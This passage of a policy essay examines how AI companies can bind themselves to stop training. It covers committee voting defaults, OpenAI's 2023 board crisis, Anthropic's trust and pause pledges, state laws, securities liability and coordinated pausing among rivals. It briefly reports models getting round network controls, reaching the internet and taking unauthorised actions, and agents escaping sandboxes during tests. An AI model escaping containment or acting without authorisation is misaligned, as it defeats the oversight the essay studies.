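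The default also affects who benefits from staying away. A quorum is the minimum number of members who must attend for a vote to count. If a ten-member committee has a quorum of seven, four members can prevent any decision by not attending. If training continues by default, those four can keep it going even when the other six, a majority of the committee, want to stop it. An odd number of members prevents ties only if everyone votes.

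A good argument for stopping by default is that managers who want to continue must then call the meeting, hand over the evidence and answer questions. If work continues by default, they gain from every delay. But a slow or divided committee could hold up safe work, and a company would probably abolish a committee that often did so. One compromise is a temporary stop that ends after a fixed time unless a majority extends it. Amodei's proposed waiting period works this way, because the agency would have to act to prolong it. The drawback is that work resumes if the committee is still deadlocked when the time runs out. For the most serious triggers, such as evidence that a model has tried to escape its developer's control, it seems better for the stop to last until a majority agrees to lift it.

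### What happened to OpenAI's board

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a board can have. It ran a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had told its investors that its mission came before their profits.

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman. The four also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. If Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three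 to three and Altman would have kept his job.

Nobody had the legal power to reverse the decision, but other people could make it unworkable. Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion for OpenAI, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone.

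Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. The directors could have kept their seats, but they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff while much the same work went on at Microsoft. Late on Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

A board has no legal power over the things a company needs most. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they cannot make engineers stay or investors provide more money.

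A more hopeful interpretation is that these directors used their power badly. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, and without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. If that was the main problem, a future board needs a better procedure and evidence it can show to staff. The directors also lacked information. Toner said in 2024 that they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

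Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, so governments have to regulate them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), also doubted that an inventive corporate structure could restrain the profit motive.

Tallarita also applied the idea of "cognitive distance", or how much people differ in their knowledge and ways of thinking, to board membership. If directors are too alike, nobody challenges their shared assumptions, but if they are too different, they may not understand each other well enough to act together. This makes it hard to choose a committee for an AI company. Members who think like the researchers may overlook the same dangers, while complete outsiders may be unable to judge the research or persuade the staff that a stop is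 justified.

WilmerHale found that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal, so the crisis is weaker evidence about how a safety halt would go than people sometimes suppose. Employees might have been more willing to accept a halt based on a published test result than the unexplained removal of a popular chief executive. But a long halt would cost employees and investors a lot of money, and they could resist it in the same ways they resisted the dismissal.

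### The companies' own bodies

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the committee became independent of management under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured on terms it negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can order safety measures, including halting a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

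These powers are binding and stronger than those of most ethics boards. But the strongest power the terms spell out is to halt a release, which does not restrict internal use. The terms bar the committee's chair from sitting on the company's board, though he may attend its meetings and see its papers. At the time of the restructuring, almost all of the Foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation was largely supervising itself.

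Anthropic divides power between a trust and its founders. It went public on 19 November 2026 and was worth $2.01 trillion at the start of trading (The Korea Times, *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, and can remove, a majority of the company's directors (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The seven co-founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), and a majority decides (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*).

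Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot vote out a board that orders an expensive pause. They and the company's lenders may still have influence because Anthropic needs their money. The Korea Times reports that the company is unprofitable, owes $6.2 billion and needs much more cash for computing power. The founders also run much of the company, so a board that acted against all seven of them could face the kind of revolt that defeated OpenAI's directors.

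Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has grown more powerful since 2023, when it was to elect one of five directors at first and three eventually, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in it. Anthropic also stresses that trustees hold no shares. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

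The prospectus gives the trustees no power to dismiss the chief executive themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they would have to act through the directors they elect. To stop a training run, they would first have to persuade or replace those directors, which could take longer than the run.

The trust can lose even its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the position in early October, shortly before the listing. The trust was entitled to elect four of seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. While the seat was empty, the founders and investors could therefore have outvoted the trust's directors.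 The prospectus gives the trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, so another vacancy could again leave its directors without a majority of those present. The trustees can prevent this by filling seats promptly. A rule suspending the chief executive's casting vote on safety questions would also help.

The writer also complained that Anthropic had not published the agreement governing the trust. The trustees choose their own successors and must receive advance notice of some decisions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Outsiders could not tell what else the agreement allowed, including whether a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust.

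Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names its two members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both know large organisations well, but neither made his career in AI research, so Tallarita's question about cognitive distance applies to them. With two members, any disagreement is a tie, so either can block the other unless the committee's rules set a default or send the question to the full board.

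An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees Anthropic's safety policy. Under the policy in force in 2025, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether the company could go ahead with a model, then informed the board and the trust. Both had to approve, so either could apparently block it. But the two people who had held the post by then, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are both co-founders, so they were close enough to the research to understand it but hardly independent of the company.

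Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, while an AGI Safety Council under DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg deals with the risks of very powerful systems. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for handling a dangerous capability go to bodies like these for approval. Their members can understand the research and act quickly, but they work for the company whose plans they approve, and the framework sets no voting rule or default for when they disagree.

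### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments.

The companies promised four layers of checks. They will monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, as will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Each company will also have an independent board committee to "oversee and receive reports from" the internal teams and outside auditors, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House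 Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems these teams and auditors find.

A committee that hears directly from auditors does not rely on managers for all its information, which would correct one weakness of OpenAI's old board. The Accord does less to give the committee power. The committee must make sure that problems get fixed, but the text does not say that it may halt training in the meantime, or how independent its members must be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, although they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

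A signatory could break its promise without legal consequences. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the Accord's steps into law as the technology develops. The Accord probably changes little for OpenAI, which already had a safety committee and outside testers, but it may matter more at companies that had no such committee.

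### Meetings every seven weeks

Boards of large American companies usually meet seven or eight times a year, about once every seven weeks. Anthropic finished three models between July and October 2026, so it was producing new models about as often as an ordinary board meets. Directors could approve a safety plan at one meeting and learn at the next that researchers had already replaced the model it covered.

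Regular board meetings would be too far apart to oversee a runaway. In the earlier 540-day illustration, without a waiting period, the seventh generation and every later one would together take about 47 days. If the board met just after the sixth generation, the runaway would be over by the board's next regular meeting seven weeks later.

Boards can meet at short notice, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but somebody has to tell the members there is a reason to meet. It would be safer if the trigger automatically required a meeting within a day or two and stopped the work until then. The rules could also let one officer order a temporary stop but require a full committee vote to lift it. A mistaken stop of a few days costs money, but the company may be unable to undo a mistaken decision to continue.

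Giving an officer that power would also relieve the board of a job it is poorly suited to. Manheim and Homewood cite Cullen and Brennan (2017), who found that boards cannot control, monitor and oversee a company all at once. The officer can watch the work every day, and the committee can decide whether a stop should last.

At an emergency meeting, the members will have little besides the company's first account of what happened. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. The committee should therefore be able to keep the stop in place while someone independent checks that account, without first proving that the model is dangerous.

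## Making a company's promise hard to withdraw

A committee can enforce a stopping rule only while the rule exists, and the company that wrote the rule can usually change it. Frontier developers' own boards or executives can amend most of their safety policies. The companies have generally made changes publicly and given reasons, but a company has the strongest motive to revise a rule just before the rule would hurt its interests.

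### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set out the safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised that if its models' abilities outran the safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, although a footnote allowed much looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Any change to the policy needed approval from Anthropic's board, which had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first but did not need its consent.

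Anthropic soon widened the exception for rivals. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

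The policy did change what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. This may have been justified, since employees who already have access are very hard to guard against. Still, a company will seldom miss a standard if it can relax the standard a week before it applies.

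Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It would delay development over a catastrophic risk only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It had hoped its thresholds would prompt governments and rivals to adopt similar rules, but for the most part they had not. It had also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not have helped anyone if it had stopped training models.

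Critics replied that Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and that an unconditional pledge was meant to hold even when they pressed ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *TIME* that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Reports can document that rise for years without requiring anyone to stop.

Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone achieves little. But that argument was just as good when the company made its promise, which lasted 29 months, so rivals and governments had reason to doubt the promise from the start.

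In June 2026 Anthropic instead offered a commitment to slow down if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. Yet Anthropic's longest publicly known training delay came after it abandoned the unconditional pledge, so its willingness to stop evidently depended on more than the wording of its policy.

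### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this exception for competition had drawn criticism.

The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has more conditions than that summary includes. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then lower its safeguards in that area only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are. The clause also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it, which the summary leaves out.

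The public acknowledgement is valuable because it would let outsiders challenge the decision. But the framework also allows a similar result with less publicity. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards for any model, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless rival could therefore lead the group to recommend weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, without the conditions attached to the special clause. OpenAI's leadership then decides whether to accept the recommendation.

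The reasoning behind the clause fits some dangers better than others. If a rival already sells a model that will help anyone attack a computer network, OpenAI's refusal to provide the same help may protect few people. But a second self-improving system adds another chance of losing control. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two companies has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its system. The chance that at least one loses control is $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%. A company that follows a reckless rival into building such a system therefore nearly doubles the danger, even if it is slightly more careful.

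OpenAI also left its promise unfinished for the most dangerous models. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's new model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity.

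### What the companies stopped in 2026

Both companies stopped work several times that year. The table gives the main cases.

| Date | Company | What it halted | For how long | Did a prior rule require it? | Who could verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Until June | No, the company judged the model too dangerous | Customers, once Anthropic had announced the model in April |
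| 20 July | OpenAI | The container service used for training | Some work later resumed | No, AI agents had compromised its research systems | OpenAI |
| Early August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements | Until it met them | In part | OpenAI |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | No | OpenAI |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | No | OpenAI |
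| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | No, it followed incidents disclosed in July | Anthropic |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | No, a model had got round network controls | OpenAI |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | No, internal tests had raised concerns | Customers could see that it was missing, but not why |
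| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No, the company set itself a higher standard | Anthropic, and possibly its embedded evaluators |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had used its two-week pause to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Anthropic's summer pause affected unreleased models. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) linked it to two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5.

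IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the model that prompted OpenAI's September training pause had reached the internet through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software vulnerabilities, escaped some environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and restarted training on 1 October.

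OpenAI judged for itself that the repairs were good enough. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes for those weaknesses either. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November, too late for them to observe the summer and September pauses.

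Only the August restrictions on Astra came close to following a rule written in advance. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. OpenAI had not yet decided whether Astra was one, but could not rule it out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused the activities that fell short of its new security requirements. This is decent evidence that a threshold can influence a company before anyone proves a model has crossed it. But OpenAI chose how strict the requirements would be, and other work on Astra continued.

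Most of the other stops followed an accident or a fresh judgement by managers. Judgement has some advantages over a fixed trigger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. A trigger tied to those tests would not have fired. But managers who stop work at their own discretion can also restart it when they choose, because they have made no promise that anyone could hold them to.

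The technical ability to stop is improving faster than the obligation to do so. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to give that order.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the best test of a pause not prompted by an accident. The company moved the start from November to January, and Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that he said the delay helped Anthropic move staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model.

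Outsiders cannot tell how much training would have happened without the delay. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Both points are fair, but the second depends on whether employees can speak safely.

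These stops also don't show what a company would do if stopping became very expensive. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its last quarter before filing came from models less than six months old. Customers might keep buying the newest available model during a long pause, but many could move to a competitor. A six-week delay puts much less of that revenue at risk than a six-month one.

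### What state law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of a company's safety policy into a legal duty. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about its compliance. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, along with regular summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. The law protects employees responsible for managing such risks if they report a serious danger, which gives some reason to hope that somebody would expose a false pause.

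But SB 53 largely lets the company decide what to promise. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so the public learns of the change after it has happened. If Anthropic's pause pledge had been in an SB 53 framework, the company could still have removed it by publishing a new version and an explanation.

The law also applies to the framework a company publishes to comply with it. It may promise less than a separate policy such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because a cautious lawyer would put few firm promises in a document the state can enforce.

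Only California's attorney general can seek the penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawfare notes that the provisions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on a developer having annual revenue of $500 million or more, so they might not cover a well-funded laboratory with few sales. Illinois's SB 315 similarly backs published safety policies with state law. A company can comply with such laws without promising to slow its research.

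Congress could also override state laws. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill in October that would have displaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, one of the company's policy staff promised to revise that part. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei now argues federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

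### What investors can enforce

When a company sells shares to the public, the US Securities Act also lets investors sue over a false statement of material fact in the sale documents, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This liability makes Anthropic's account of its training delay more believable. Its prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to strengthen protection against theft of the company's models. Amodei's essay five weeks later added a second aim, better alignment.

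Fear of such lawsuits may also make companies more candid. Anthropic made two statements in November about its threshold for accelerated research, and the one addressed to investors was more worrying.

Securities law punishes false statements, however, and a change of plan does not make an earlier statement false. A company that honestly says in October that it intends to pause can decide in December to go ahead. Courts also tend to dismiss vague assurances, such as a promise to take safety seriously, as statements that no reasonable investor would rely on. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep their promises vague.

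Investor lawsuits are also limited because investors sue to recover money they have lost. If a company secretly broke a pause and its shares rose, shareholders would have little to claim, however much danger the company had created for everyone else. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors like delays.

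The prospectus makes it easier for Anthropic to stop. It warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress against less constrained competitors and that training pauses could delay revenue, so shareholders will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told. But The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company's earlier draft also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive. Management could cite that just as easily if it wanted to continue.

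OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so the special liability for public offerings does not apply to it. It can still be liable for fraud when it sells shares privately, but investors generally have to show that it deceived them knowingly or recklessly.

### Charters, notice and outside consent

A company could put its stopping rule in its charter, the founding document that sets out the powers of its directors and shareholders. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors can change an internal policy on their own but need a shareholder vote to amend the charter. The charter can also require a larger majority, or the separate consent of one class of shareholders. A future chief executive would then have to persuade shareholders before dropping the rule.

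The protection depends on who holds the votes. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that Anthropic's founders, who already hold a majority of the ordinary votes, can join with employees to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees have special shares for certain votes, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. A pause clause in such a charter would keep impatient outside investors from forcing the company to abandon its promise, but it would do little to stop the founders and staff if they agreed to remove it.

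A charter clause also needs somebody to enforce it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In a listed company of this kind, shareholders with $2 million of stock can sue over that duty, but members of the public cannot. Courts usually defer to directors on how to do this balancing. A clause forbidding a particular training run until a named test was complete would be much easier to enforce than a general duty to benefit humanity.

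Notice periods address the timing problem. If a company had to publish any proposed loosening of its safety policy 90 days before adopting it, it could not rewrite a rule in the week the rule first applied, as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025. Staff, journalists and regulators would have three months to object, and rivals would know that the old promise held until then. The first Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect but set no minimum interval, so an hour's notice would have been enough.

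The 90-day notice period must also apply to changes in the notice rule itself, or the board could abolish it overnight. A company could also announce a looser policy every quarter as a precaution, then adopt any policy whose notice period had ended. Making unused notices expire could prevent this. Even a well-written notice period only delays a determined company, though three months may be long enough to cover the decision that matters.

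Requiring outside consent is stronger because someone outside the company can refuse. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would have had this power over the Responsible Scaling Policy if the board had needed the Trust's approval, not just its opinion. A state official could also hold this power. OpenAI, for instance, negotiated the terms of its safety committee's role with two state attorneys general, so it cannot treat that role as a purely internal matter.

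Whoever must consent to changes in the promise needs enough independence to refuse and enough knowledge to recognise a sensible amendment. Thresholds go out of date quickly, and an outsider who blocked every revision could leave a company following tests that no longer measured anything useful. An outsider who relied on the company for information or fees might approve whatever it proposed. Rival developers have the knowledge and a strong interest in stopping a competitor from quietly dropping its promise. They will ask for something in return, usually the same power to refuse changes that they grant the company, and a promise made to them can become a contract.

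## Agreements and contracts between rival developers

Rival developers can promise one another restraint by making separate public statements, promising to slow down if others do, adopting a shared procedure for pausing, or signing a contract under which a company that breaks its word loses money. The stricter forms give each company more reason to trust the others, but companies are less willing to accept them. By the end of 2026, the leading developers had mostly offered one another the looser kinds of promise.

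### Statements without a bargain

The plan Amodei published in September 2026 had three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. He called some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging", because competition law may forbid them, and wrote that they would need government support.

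His rivals replied within days. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. They could then still use those capabilities to build the next model. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, counts Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the plan's supporters. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed to Meta's own delay of its Muse model, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

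Of these replies, only Altman's included a specific promise, which was for inspection rather than a slower pace. The promise probably doesn't legally bind OpenAI. A contract generally requires each side to give something in exchange for what it gets. Altman did not make his pledge in exchange for Amodei's, so either man could withdraw without owing the other anything.

Public statements can still spread good practice. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few candidates. That may work for a practice that requires little sacrifice and appeals to staff, but even the promise about evaluators has proved hard to keep in full. thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the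 Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. Slowing research is a far bigger sacrifice than hosting an evaluator, so companies have much less reason to copy it.

A company that slows down alone will also tend to slow only as much as it can without falling too far behind its competitors. On 30 November Anthropic announced its waiting period and OpenAI proposed its capability ceiling, but neither made its offer conditional on the other's. According to Business Standard, OpenAI wanted common standards so that companies that took longer over safety would not lose out to faster competitors, and said that its own pause in September had hurt it competitively. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought Anthropic's offer far too small. He had earlier compared the industry to a car doing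 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85.

### Promises with a condition attached

A conditional commitment binds a company only if named others verifiably do the same, which removes most of the disadvantage of going first. Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down was conditional in this way. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company gave few specifics beyond a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the offer was genuine.

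The wording of the promise doesn't show whether he is right, because a company could publish the same sentence whether it hopes to slow down or never intends to. The promise would be more informative if it named the rivals the company was waiting for, described the evidence the company would accept, and listed the work it would then stop. Outsiders could then see when the condition had been met, and the company would be embarrassed to continue that work.

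Conditional promises can also fail to slow anyone down, even when they are sincere. Suppose that company A promises to slow down if B does, and B promises to slow down if A does. Both keep their word if they both slow down, but they also keep it if they both race, because neither condition is met. Treaties deal with this by taking effect for everyone at once after enough parties have joined, but the threshold has to be chosen carefully. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and some of them have not ratified it. The Paris climate agreement needed only 55 parties that together produced 55% of the world's emissions, and it took effect within a year of its adoption.

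If an AI agreement required every capable developer to join, any one of them could block it. An agreement among two or three leaders could start much sooner. Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, a deal between those two would cover most of the frontier. Neither would want to stay bound while an outsider overtook it, so the deal would still need a term such as a right to leave if a company that hadn't signed came within an agreed distance of the leaders.

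In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to later agreements. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that the text had not changed since at least March 2019.

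This promise would be most valuable when one careful developer was far ahead. It is much harder to apply when two companies are close, since each can claim to be ahead. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how likely that rival is to succeed, and the Charter gives competitors no right to challenge its decision. Even if OpenAI kept the promise, the leader would not have to slow down. With OpenAI helping instead of competing, the leader could be more cautious, but it could also finish sooner.

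Nobody has yet built the tools that a serious conditional agreement would need. In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies petitioned the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, did not promise to slow anything down, and the petition does not bind them or their employers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

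### A shared procedure for pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, described in some detail what rivals might agree to do. Their proposal has five steps.

1. Evaluators test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
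3. The other developers are told, and they stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and puts better safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one it failed.

The procedure would apply each time a model failed, unlike a single moratorium. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer comply.

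| Version | What obliges developers to pause | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally, though employees may speak out | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
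| Pausing requirements | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett would accept voluntary pausing only as a stopgap and think the law should eventually require pauses. In the meantime, they favour a single mutual auditor, which would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer and could tell developers about a competitor's failure without the companies having to talk to one another. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership.

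One weakness of the mutual auditor, not shown in the table, is that each developer would have a contract with the auditor but not with its rivals. If OpenAI broke its contract, Anthropic might have no right to sue, and the auditor would have to act against one of its few customers. The developers could solve this by giving one another the right to enforce the auditor's contracts, but that would bring back some of the direct dealing between competitors that the auditor was meant to avoid.

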